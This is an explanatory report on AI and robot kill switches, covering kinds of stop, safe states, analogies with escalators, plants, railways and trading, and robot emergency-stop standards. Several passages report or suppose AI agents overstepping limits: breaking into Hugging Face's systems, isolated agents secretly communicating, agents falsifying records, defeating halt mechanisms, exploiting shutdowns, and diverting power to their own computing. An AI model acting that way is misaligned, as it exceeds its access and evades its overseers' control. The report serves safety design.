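# Kill switches for AI and robotic systems: how they are designed, who controls them, and what legal personality would change

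## What a kill switch is and what it has to do

A kill switch stops a machine or computer system quickly when it becomes dangerous. On a factory machine it is usually a red button. On many treadmills it is a magnetic key that the runner clips to a waistband, so a fall pulls the key out and stops the belt. For an AI system it can be a command, a withdrawn permission or a cut in electrical power. An ordinary shutdown follows an orderly sequence that protects the equipment, but a kill switch usually gives up some of that protection for speed. Its designers also keep it simple enough for a frightened bystander to use.

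A kill switch is any quick way of halting a system in an emergency. Engineers call a kill switch on a machine an emergency stop. *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts and that serves to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress.

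*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) begins with two events that made the subject urgent in 2026. In June, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress responded with bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in a House committee on 26 November (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

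### What there is to stop in an AI system

A model is a trained AI program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. It is made up of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer is the organisation that makes the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, for example at a shop's help desk or in a hospital's booking system. Often these are different firms, and a third firm owns the computers on which the model runs.

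A model on its own only produces output. In Perez's example, a model outputs a request to send an email, but the email is sent only if another program with access to the mail account carries out the request. An agent is a model joined to software of this kind, which lets it act over many steps by running code, browsing the web or using accounts. Some agents only propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously and people can intervene only by overriding them.

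The program around the model is conventional software, so whoever controls it can stop the agent without changing the model, whatever the model outputs. They can revoke the program's credentials (its passwords and digital keys), close the account or cut the connection.

### Five acts under one name

The term "kill switch" covers controls with very different consequences. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, uses it for both an emergency shutdown by a human and a control that cuts off an AI system's internet access. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, use it more narrowly for halting a task in progress before any harmful action completes. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS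 LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill's requirement therefore includes the ability to slow a system without stopping it.

Five acts are worth keeping apart.

| Act | What it ends | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Halting one action | A single task, such as one payment or one movement of a robot's arm; the system stays on | Yes: an operator can start the task again |
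| Pausing the system | All of its activity, for the time being | Yes: an operator restarts it |
| Cutting off users | Access for some people; the system may go on running for others | Yes: the provider restores access |
| Withdrawing the system from service | All use of it; the owner keeps the machine or the weights | Yes, though usually after repairs and fresh checks |
| Deleting the system | The software or weights themselves | No, unless a copy survives |

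The last column describes the system, not its effects. As Perez points out, a successful stop does not undo what the system has already done. If someone halts an agent midway through a batch of payments, the first half of the money is already gone. The agent may also leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions to other services that will still be carried out after it stops. Stopping the agent cleanly requires finding and cancelling each of these.

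An order for one act can also lead to a larger one. The June order required Anthropic only to cut off certain users, but the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages up to 1 July. Drafters of such orders, or of contracts with similar clauses, should name the act they want and check that the operator can perform it without taking a larger one.

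Deletion needs the most caution. Perez counts model-deletion orders among the powers that courts and agencies already have. Deletion is the only act on the list that nobody can reverse, and its success is the hardest to verify, because weights can be copied like any other file. If a developer has published a model's weights, deleting its own copy changes very little. Deletion can also destroy what investigators need to find out what went wrong. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found none that fully specifies what must be preserved when a system is stopped.

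### Safe state and fail-safe

A stop succeeds when the system reaches a safe state, the condition in which it causes no further danger. A guide from the equipment maker Schneider Electric quotes the definition in the international standard for safety systems in process plants: "State of the process when safety is achieved". This is nearly circular, and probably has to be, because what counts as safe depends entirely on the system. If a car's engine begins to fail on a motorway, stopping in the fast lane with the engine off puts the car in more danger than it was in while moving. Its safe state is on the hard shoulder, and the driver needs steering and some remaining speed to get there.

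So switching a system off may not make it safe. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?*, a post on an engineers' forum, notes that some industrial processes have a safe state only while they keep running. The ISO standard allows for this by exempting machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Perez observes that legislators who want AI systems to halt in a safe state have rarely specified what would count as one.

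A fail-safe system is designed to enter a safe state when it loses power or signal. Ordinary train brakes work this way. Compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure drops, and each carriage applies its own brakes with air from a tank on board. Nobody has to notice the fault or decide anything. However, a harmless leak also stops the train. The designer also has to know first which state is safe, because a car designed to lock its wheels when it lost power could stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

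### Four questions to ask of any stop

Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, dislikes the vocabulary of buttons and switches. In his view it makes stopping look like a purely technical matter with two positions, running and not running, when a workable stop also needs rules about who acts and on what grounds. He puts four questions to any arrangement for stopping something:

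1. What does the technology allow people to stop, at what point, how quickly and with what collateral harm? (He calls this "technical affordances".)
2. Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection? ("Interruption authority".)
3. What evidence or signal is enough to justify stopping? ("Epistemic triggers".)
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting the stop? ("Epistemic standing".)

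He adds that the law must also settle who is responsible for a stop that fails, comes too late or is unjustified, and when operation may resume. Answering one of these four questions does not answer the others. In the June dispute, for example, Anthropic had the technical means to cut off access, but the parties disagreed about who should have the power to demand it, on what evidence, and who should have the final say on whether the models were safe.

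A red button beside a machine stops that machine's dangerous movements. Under the ISO standard, it must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones, such as the release of a trapped person. The stop must stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Perez would let anyone present use the simplest stops, with penalties afterwards for misuse. The evidence of danger, such as a sleeve caught in a roller, is easy to see and takes no training to understand.

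This is so easy largely because of one clause in the standard. Designers must build the function so that the decision to press "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". They must also make sure that the stop creates no additional hazards and needs no further intervention. Because the designers have worked out the consequences of stopping long before the emergency, the person at the button only has to see the danger and act.

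An agent that pays a company's invoices might begin to pay fraudulent ones. The company can revoke the agent's access to the bank, the developer can refuse to run the model for that customer, or the firm that owns the servers can shut them down. Each of these steps may stop only part of the activity. Without bank access, the agent might still email a colleague or another program with instructions to pay. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable agent, unlike an escalator or a train, can model the mechanism for halting it and act to defeat it.

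The authority to stop such a system is also divided. According to Perez, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of it, but none of them can stop all of it, and no single public or private body has the authority to do so. The clerk who first notices an odd invoice may have no permissions over the agent.

Evidence is harder to get than it is at the roller. Each payment may look normal, with the fraud visible only in the pattern of payments. Part of the record comes from the agent itself, which may have made mistakes or falsified it. The firm running the system largely decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and it may lose money by stopping. Knowledge of the problem is also split among the developer, who knows how the model tends to fail, the company, which knows what its invoices should look like, and an unpaid supplier, who knows that something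 has gone wrong. Perez finds nothing in the law that would bring their accounts together.

The same problem underlies all four answers. The ISO standard relies on the designer to assess the effects of a stop in advance, for one machine in one place. The effects of stopping an agent depend on what it has access to and what it is doing at the time, so much of the assessment falls to whoever has to decide quickly whether to stop it.

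Sources disagree about how far this difficulty extends. The Indian Express (2026) reported that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, partly because the machines behind an AI system sit in many data centres with their own backup systems, but it cited no survey. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in an interview quoted by Giella that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he wants policymakers to require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) supports his claim about shutdown, describing it as relatively straightforward technically as long as AI systems remain inside data centres.

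*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) partly reconciles these positions. It calls the off switch a practical and effective safeguard in many settings for a model on known infrastructure. This assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Where a process runs across several systems and organisations, or other people have already acted on its outputs, switching off the original system may help but not end the process. Gates's remark addresses the worry that a known system might resist being switched off, but not the worry that nobody knows which system to switch off. Hugging Face had the latter problem in July, when its staff stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. That delay is a good argument for the monitoring Gates wants,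 but a shutdown mechanism is still necessary because somebody who has traced the danger needs a way to halt it.

### Two questions about legal status

The "legal status" of a kill switch can mean two things. The first is whether the law should require developers and deployers to have one, specify who may use it, and protect it against tampering or abuse. Legislators are debating this now.

The other concerns the machine. A legal person is any entity, such as a human or a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A legislature or court that gave a robot or an AI system this status would have to decide whether an owner or a government could still switch the machine off. The answer could differ among the five acts, because a pause leaves the legal person in existence, while deletion might end it.

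## Choosing the kind of stop: escalators, chemical plants, railways and trading systems

The right kind of stop depends on what happens after the machine halts. People can still walk on a stopped escalator, but a chemical reactor may overheat, and a stopped train is in the path of the one behind it. When a trading program stops, its owner still holds everything it has bought. Perez treats the escalator, the process plant and the railway as separate types of stopping problem, and AI agents as another type that combines their difficulties. He does not include trading systems, but they are the older technology closest to an AI agent with money to spend, and regulators already have rules for halting them.

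### Escalators: a button for anyone

An escalator's stop button cuts power to the motor and applies the brakes, which then hold the steps still, according to Technical Safety BC, which regulates escalator safety in British Columbia, Canada. On one escalator that Technical Safety BC examined, a permanent magnet applied the brake and electricity held it off, so an interruption in the safety circuit would also have stopped the steps. Nobody needs permission to press the button, and The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs public transport in and around Boston, as saying that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency".

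The MBTA issued that statement after a fatal accident at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator, and his clothes caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on surveillance video obtained by NBC Boston, reports that more than a dozen people passed him over the next 22 minutes and that two of them briefly tried to help. Nobody pressed the stop button until an MBTA employee reached the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Accounts of the call for help conflict. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after about 18 minutes, which brought the staff, while Infobae reports that nobody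 had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived.

On 31 July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. The person ahead of her pressed the button, according to the MBTA's account in a Boston television report (WHDH, 2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The rider went to hospital with what the MBTA described as a hand injury (Axios, 2026).

Between the two accidents, the MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The campaign may have helped, but one rescue is weak evidence that it did. News of the death could also have prompted riders to use them. And the woman in July had somebody directly ahead of her on the steps, while many of the people who passed McCluskey were on a staircase alongside.

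Indifference doesn't fully explain the first case. Perez cites research on CCTV footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Two people did step in at Davis, but they pulled at the man when they could have stopped the escalator. Training doesn't remove the problem. Pilots must abandon a landing if the aircraft comes in unstable, for instance too fast or too high, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Anyone specifying a stop button should therefore assume that many people who see the danger won't think of the button. *Escalator Safety* (2026), a page of advice from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, recommends that riders note where the buttons are before stepping on.

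Making a stop button more noticeable also makes it easier to misuse. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London deters pranks with a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Catching pranksters is harder, because a button that anyone can press doesn't record who pressed it.

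Sudden stops can injure escalator riders. *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems* describes conflicting demands on the brake. If the brake is too weak for a full escalator going down, the steps speed up and people pile up at the bottom. If it is too strong for a nearly empty one, the few riders lose their balance and suffer cuts, bruises and sometimes trapped fingers. Elevator World's *Innovative Technologies That Improve Escalator Passenger Safety* gives the maximum deceleration as 1.0 metre per second squared in the European standard and 0.91 in the American one. At the European limit, an escalator moving at half a metre per second stops in half a second, within 12.5 centimetres. For routine stops, Washington's escalators used a "glide stop" that slowed them over as much as a metre and a half.

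Mechanical faults can set off the same sudden stop. EMSD, the Hong Kong department that collects reports of escalator failures, lists a case from November 2024 in which a slack drive chain triggered an emergency stop and a passenger was hurt. Still, a needless stop usually leads to a fall, whereas McCluskey died for lack of a stop. Because the second harm is so much worse, it makes sense to let anyone press the button and to accept some false alarms. In another Canadian case that Technical Safety BC investigated, a passer-by pressed the button only because the escalator was making loud noises, and a loose guide track turned out to be damaging the steps.

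A stop also has to be connected to whatever is causing the harm. In 2023 a gearbox failure disabled all the brakes on a descending escalator at Granville station in Vancouver, and the weight of the riders then drove the steps. Technical Safety BC's *Granville Station Escalator Runaway Incident* reports that the escalator ran too fast several times, including after somebody had pressed the stop button, and that riders fell in a heap at the bottom. The button cut power to a motor that was no longer moving the steps. Similarly, revoking an AI agent's password would not stop the agent if it had a second one.

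The closest robotic counterpart is a slow machine that stands safely when it stops, such as a floor-cleaning robot in a supermarket. Shoppers can see if it runs into somebody, and once stopped it is at worst an obstacle. Some software is also suitable, since halting a chatbot mid-reply rarely hurts anyone.

The comparison with escalators fails when the people present cannot use the stop. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child. The child can see the smoke, just as a passenger can see a trapped sleeve, but has no account with the service and no permission to give the agent orders. An ordinary switch on the oven, wired so that the agent cannot override it, would let anyone present stop the oven, as on an escalator. No such switch is possible for a fraudulent payment, which nobody nearby can see.

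### Chemical plants: a shutdown in order

Cutting all the power to a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. In one common kind of reactor, two liquids react and give off heat, and cold water running through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. If an operator cuts all the power, the cooling pump stops, but the liquids already in the vessel keep reacting. They get hotter, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat, and the pressure rises until something vents or bursts.

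A plant of this kind needs what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. Engineers design it in advance and give the automatic part of it to a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that takes the plant to its safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. For the reactor above, the sequence might run like this:

1. Sensors measure the temperature and pressure in the vessel. Designers often fit three of each and act when two agree, so that one broken sensor can neither force a shutdown nor block one.
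2. The logic unit compares the readings with limits that engineers fixed when they designed the plant. At the lower limit an alarm calls the operator, who may be able to correct the fault.
3. At the higher limit the unit acts without waiting for anybody. It closes the feed valves, so that no fresh liquid enters.
4. Cooling and stirring continue, because the liquid already inside still has heat to lose.
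5. If the pressure keeps rising, it pushes open a relief valve, which sends the gas to equipment that burns or absorbs it. Walls and basins around the vessel catch what escapes.
6. When the vessel is cool and its pressure has fallen, operators turn off the pumps.

Each layer is there in case the one before it fails. If the operator misses the alarm and the feed valve sticks, the relief valve can still open without electricity or a decision from anyone.

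The plant can still be fail-safe, although "off" is the wrong state for some of its parts. Compressed air might hold the feed valve open against a spring, so that the valve shuts if the air supply fails. The cooling valve's spring pushes the other way, so that valve opens. The pump needs backup power. Perez notes that most plants in the industry are designed to shut down when power or a signal is lost, although the international standard does not require it.

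The law also allows for a shutdown sequence. A US court that halts work because of imminent danger must let the employer stop "in a safe and orderly manner". Federal rules assign an emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", although California's refinery rules also let other employees recommend one. Machinery standards put an immediate power cut and a controlled halt in separate stop categories. Even the US order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 let aircraft already in the air continue flying until they landed.

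These stops work only if something triggers them. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at 2:51 a.m., but the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes. The cause was actually liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. At a factory in Glasgow in 2004, corroded underground pipework leaked gas into a basement that had no gas detector, so no alarm could sound before the explosion. Attackers can also target the logic unit, as they did with the Triton malware in 2017.

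Some robots have the same problem as the reactor. A drone that loses power falls, and an arm that goes limp may drop the engine block it is carrying. Software agents can have it too. If an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one and loses its access halfway through, some records may exist in both places and others in neither. A better sequence would be to refuse new work, finish or undo the transfer in progress, cancel the tasks the agent has scheduled, and only then withdraw its access.

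However, a misbehaving agent, unlike a reactor, can use the extra minutes of an orderly shutdown against its operators, especially if the shutdown relies on the agent to do its own cleanup. Designers should give the cleanup to a separate program or a person, and should be ready to skip it when the agent is doing more harm than an abrupt halt would. A recent backup of the records makes that choice much easier.

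The trigger is harder to carry over to AI. Engineers can write down the dangerous temperature of a given mixture years in advance because it depends on chemistry. Perez describes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would cross a threshold. In his other scenario, an agent in charge of a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and their output returns only over days. A safe state for such a system has to include a way of running the plants without the agent.

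### Railways: tell the others, then hold the train

Railway signals divide a line into stretches and let one train at a time into each. When a train breaks down, the driver behind has to learn of it while there is still room to brake. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London gave the guard at the back of the stalled train the job of warning that driver. Perez found that the company's rule book required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping detonators to the rail on the way. These were small explosive charges that went off when a wheel passed over them, and a driver who heard one had to stop and then go forward cautiously.

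Under the same rule book, a driver who heard an explosion and then no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal, so trains stopped when communication failed. Computer engineers use a similar rule with the keep-alive signal, a message that must keep arriving for a system to keep running.

As trains got faster, following trains needed more room to stop, and the guard's walk became too long. Crews began to call the signalman by telephone or radio. They also carried a wire with a clip at each end. The signalling system detects trains by passing a current through the rails, and clipping the wire across both rails makes the system register that stretch of track as occupied. The signals protecting the stretch then turn to danger automatically.

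Passengers have never had quite the same power. The British law of 1868 gave them a way to communicate with the crew, and the alarms on current carriages still work largely on that principle. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can stop immediately or wait until the next station. The decision is left to the driver because the driver and the controllers know where the train can safely stop. If the passenger's handle stopped the train at once during a fire in a tunnel, it would hold everybody in the smoke, far from an exit, with other trains coming up behind.

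People who use an alarm that only sends a message need a reply. In August 2013 an electrical fault in a motor filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, but the doors stayed shut and no staff were in sight, so about thirteen people, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear spread because passengers "perceived little or no response". Perez points out that they had used the alarm properly and that it had worked as designed. In May 2023 around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off an Underground train at Clapham Common while two of its six cars were still in the tunnel. The investigators listed the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor.

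False alarms also cause more disruption on a rail network than on an escalator, where a prank affects only the people riding it. The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of the alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly 19 minutes each.

A stopped train needs brakes that will keep it in place. On the evening of 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own and relied on air brakes as well. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, switched off the electrical breakers in the cab.

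No locomotive was then running to supply air to the brakes. Unlike the fail-safe brakes on ordinary carriages, a locomotive's own air brakes need pressure to stay on, so they weakened as the air leaked away. The train began to roll just before one in the morning and derailed in the centre of the town at about 1:15. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Shutting down the burning locomotive that night was sensible, but it undid the earlier stop, because that locomotive was also keeping the parked train in place. The Canadian government responded by requiring railways to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives and to remove the reverser, the control that sets the direction of travel. It also forbade them to leave a locomotive unattended on a main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

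A fleet of delivery robots resembles a railway, because a robot that halts in a narrow aisle may block the others or cause a collision. A group of software agents that pass work to each other is similar. If one agent checks invoices and another pays them unless the first objects, halting the first removes the only check on payments. Under the Metropolitan's rule, the second agent would wait. A software stop also has to hold, because many servers automatically restart a program that stops. Whoever halts an agent should first find out what else depends on it, then disable the automatic restart and withdraw the agent's access.

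The comparison with railways weakens because agents from different companies have no common controller, and their operators cannot be sure which agents are connected. On a railway, every track is on a plan and one set of rules binds all the drivers. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and organised a message board. An operator who had halted one agent and warned its known neighbours would have missed most of that network.

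### Trading systems: limits before the stop

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program that should have filled 212 small customer orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new software for its order-routing system, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, that setting switched the old function back on, and it sent order after order to the market without registering that the customers already had their shares.

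In 45 minutes, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. By the end Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. The loss came from getting out of those positions.

Knight's staff had the right to stop their own program, but they did not know which program was at fault. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the emergency, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

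A quicker button would have been of limited help. Trades averaged nearly 1,500 a second, so almost 90,000 would have gone through if a person had taken one minute to understand the problem and act, and stopping would not have reversed them. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but it had not connected the limit to a system that could block orders automatically. At that morning's average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second.

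American rules already required an automatic block. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, makes a broker check orders before they reach an exchange. In practice, software compares each order's price and size with preset limits, checks for signs that it duplicates another order, and adds it to the total that the customer or the firm has at risk. The software blocks any order that fails one of these checks. The broker must keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot loosen them. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million.

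The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, add a cut-off. They require a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unfilled orders on any exchange. Exchanges must be able to cancel a member's orders too. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so it can leave a firm exposed, for example if it has bought one share and was about to sell a related one to balance the risk. The limit caps the loss before anybody has noticed a problem, and the cut-off lets a person stop the trading afterwards.

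Perez describes an AI agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and he notes that undoing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. The trading rules fit such an agent well, and they also fit agents that pay invoices or order stock. A company could have its bank refuse any payment above a set amount, or refuse all further payments once the day's total reaches a ceiling. Even if the agent were as wrong as Knight's program, the company would lose no more than the ceiling each day until somebody noticed.

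This works because money is easy to count. An email to a customer or a change to a hospital's software has no price, and a single one can do serious damage. A company can limit an agent to fifty emails an hour, but the limit will not catch the one that discloses a patient's records. For such actions, the gate has to assess the content, which is much less reliable than comparing two numbers. Some actions will need a person's approval first, and the agent will lose much of the speed that made it attractive.

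### From hazard to kind of stop

Most systems need more than one of these arrangements. An AI agent that directs a warehouse's robots and orders its stock would need a spending limit, an orderly way for the robots to put down their loads, a warning to the other robots, and a stop button on each machine for anyone standing next to it. Each "yes" to the questions below therefore adds a requirement.

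| Question about the hazard | What the stop needs if the answer is yes | Older example | AI or robotic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people nearby see the danger, and is the machine harmless when it halts? | A conspicuous button that anyone may press | Escalator | Floor-cleaning robot |
| Can an abrupt halt cause harm? | A planned sequence, carried out by something other than the system being stopped | Chemical plant | Drone in flight; agent moving records between databases |
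| Do other systems depend on this one or share its space? | A warning to them, a rule that silence means stop, and a way to hold the halted system | Railway | Fleet of delivery robots; agents that pass work to each other |
| Can serious damage occur before a person reacts? | Automatic limits on each action and on the total, plus a cut-off for whatever is pending | Trading program | Agent that can pay or trade |

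## Building an emergency stop for a robot

When an AI system does physical harm, the usual obstacle to stopping it is technical. Perez had two AI models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. By their classification, roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept had no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, physical harms mostly involved a lack of technical means, while informational and economic harms mostly involved a lack of anyone with the legal or institutional power to order a stop. The models may have misjudged individual cases, but the contrast is plausible, because a worker beside a robot rarely needs permission to stop it but does need a working button.

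Suppose a company is designing a wheeled robot that carries boxes around a warehouse and lifts them with an arm. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, divides the relevant European standards into three layers: general rules on assessing risk at the top, then rules on particular safeguards such as emergency stops, then rules for a single type of machine. According to ISO, if two layers conflict, the rules for the specific machine take precedence. The designer should therefore start with ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 10218, on industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part on the robot and another on the installation around it.

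### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power that drives the movement.

| Stop category | What happens | Allowed for an emergency stop? | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors ends at once | Yes | The motors go dead and spring-loaded brakes close |
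| 1 | The control system halts the machine under power, then cuts the power | Yes | The wheels slow in a straight line, the arm halts, and the power goes off |
| 2 | The control system halts the machine and leaves the power on | No | The robot waits at a crossing with its motors holding it in position |

The standard describes a category 0 stop as uncontrolled, meaning that the control system no longer controls the movement, though brakes may still act. This category suits a machine whose control system might be faulty. It isn't always the quickest way to stop, because a heavy blade without a brake keeps spinning after the power is cut, while a powered motor could slow it down.

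A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the robot to a halt, but the control system must keep working for another second or so. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has stopped.

A Category 2 stop is unsuitable for emergencies because it leaves the power on, so a fault or a stray command could set the machine moving again. It is useful for routine interruptions, such as when the robot waits for somebody to cross its path. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, allows this kind of stop for operational reasons but requires monitoring to ensure that the machine stays stopped.

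ISO lets the designer choose between categories 0 and 1 and set the rate of deceleration and any shutdown sequence. It also notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running. One of its examples is a magnetic chuck, which holds a metal part in place and might release it if the current failed. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors at once may therefore need to leave other circuits live.

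### Why the button is a backup

A worker who sees the robot heading for a colleague might need a second to find and press the button. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.5 metres in that time, before it begins to stop. If the person in danger is alone and has an arm trapped, there may be nobody who can press it.

Both ISO and the European Union treat the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection. A fence keeps people away from a fixed arm, and a switch on its gate stops the arm when the gate opens. A mobile robot can carry a laser scanner that measures the distance to objects ahead and stops the robot if one gets too close. These devices work even if nobody notices the danger. The emergency stop button is for dangers they miss, such as a box wedged in the arm and about to burst.

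People who work close to a moving arm, for example while teaching it a new path, need a faster way to stop it than a button on the wall. The ISO standard for industrial robots provides for a three-position enabling switch, which the worker holds in one hand. The arm can move only while the switch is in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either.

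Pressing the emergency stop does not protect a technician who then climbs into the machine. ISO specifically excludes it as a way to prevent unexpected start-up, because a colleague could reset the button without knowing that anyone is inside. Before entering, the technician should disconnect the machine from its energy sources and lock the disconnecting switch.

Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, advises making the button red on a yellow background and using a symbol instead of text if it needs a label. Deciding how much the button should stop is harder. In a warehouse with a hundred robots, a wall button might halt one robot, one aisle or the whole building. The Machinery Regulation requires the button to stop connected equipment too if leaving it running would be dangerous. If a conveyor kept feeding boxes to a halted robot, they might pile up and fall on somebody. Stopping everything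 isn't automatically safer, as the chemical plants showed, so the designer has to define the area each button controls and make it obvious to people nearby.

### How reliable the stop has to be

Engineers express the reliability of a safety function as a performance level, a letter from a to e defined in ISO 13849-1, whose current edition dates from 2023. To find the level a machine needs, they ask how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether those people could get out of the way.

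The warehouse robot could crush somebody's leg, which counts as a serious injury, and workers share the aisles with it all day. For the function that stops the robot when a person is in its path, the method gives level d if workers can usually step aside and level e if the aisles are too narrow for that. The emergency stop button can have a lower level because it is a backup, but ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, sets a minimum of c.

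Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the stop unable to work when somebody needs it. The last column below applies these ranges to a fleet of 250 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, or one million hours a year in total.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 a year |
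| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 to 10 a year |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 to 3 a year |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | One every 1 to 10 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | One every 10 to 100 years |

Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a fault can injure someone only if an emergency happens before somebody finds it. But the table shows why a level that sounds strict for one robot may be too lax for a large fleet.

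The figure covers the whole chain from the button to the brake. Suppose the button has 1 dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the logic unit has 0.5, and the switches that cut motor power have 3. The total is 4.5 per 10 million hours, which is level d. Adding a radio link with 8 dangerous failures per 10 million hours would raise the total to 12.5 and reduce the stop to level c.

Besides using better parts, designers often improve the figure by running two separate circuits from the button, each able to cut the power, and having the logic unit compare them. If a contact in one circuit welds shut, the other can still cut the power, and the mismatch reveals the fault. The protection fails if one event disables both circuits, such as a forklift crushing a cable that carries both.

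A performance level accounts well for hardware faults such as worn contacts and failed chips, but not for every kind of failure. A camera system that has never encountered a person crouching under a table can miss one even when all its hardware works. A designer who uses AI to detect people should back it up with a simpler device, such as a scanner that stops the robot for any object within a fixed distance. The level also gives little indication of whether the stop suits the machine. ISO (2023) matches the clauses of ISO 13849-1 to European legal requirements, and for emergency stops the match covers only the specification of the safety function.

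### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps its full speed while its sensors and electronics react, then slows down as it brakes. The stopping distance is the sum of these two parts:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the warehouse robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 0.56 metres while braking, about 1 metre in all. At 3 metres per second it would need 3.15 metres, because braking distance quadruples when speed doubles. Slowing down near people is therefore one of the most effective safety measures.

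ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, somebody walking towards the robot also covers almost 1.7 metres in the 1.05 seconds it takes to stop. The scanner has to detect them about 2.7 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement errors and an outstretched arm.

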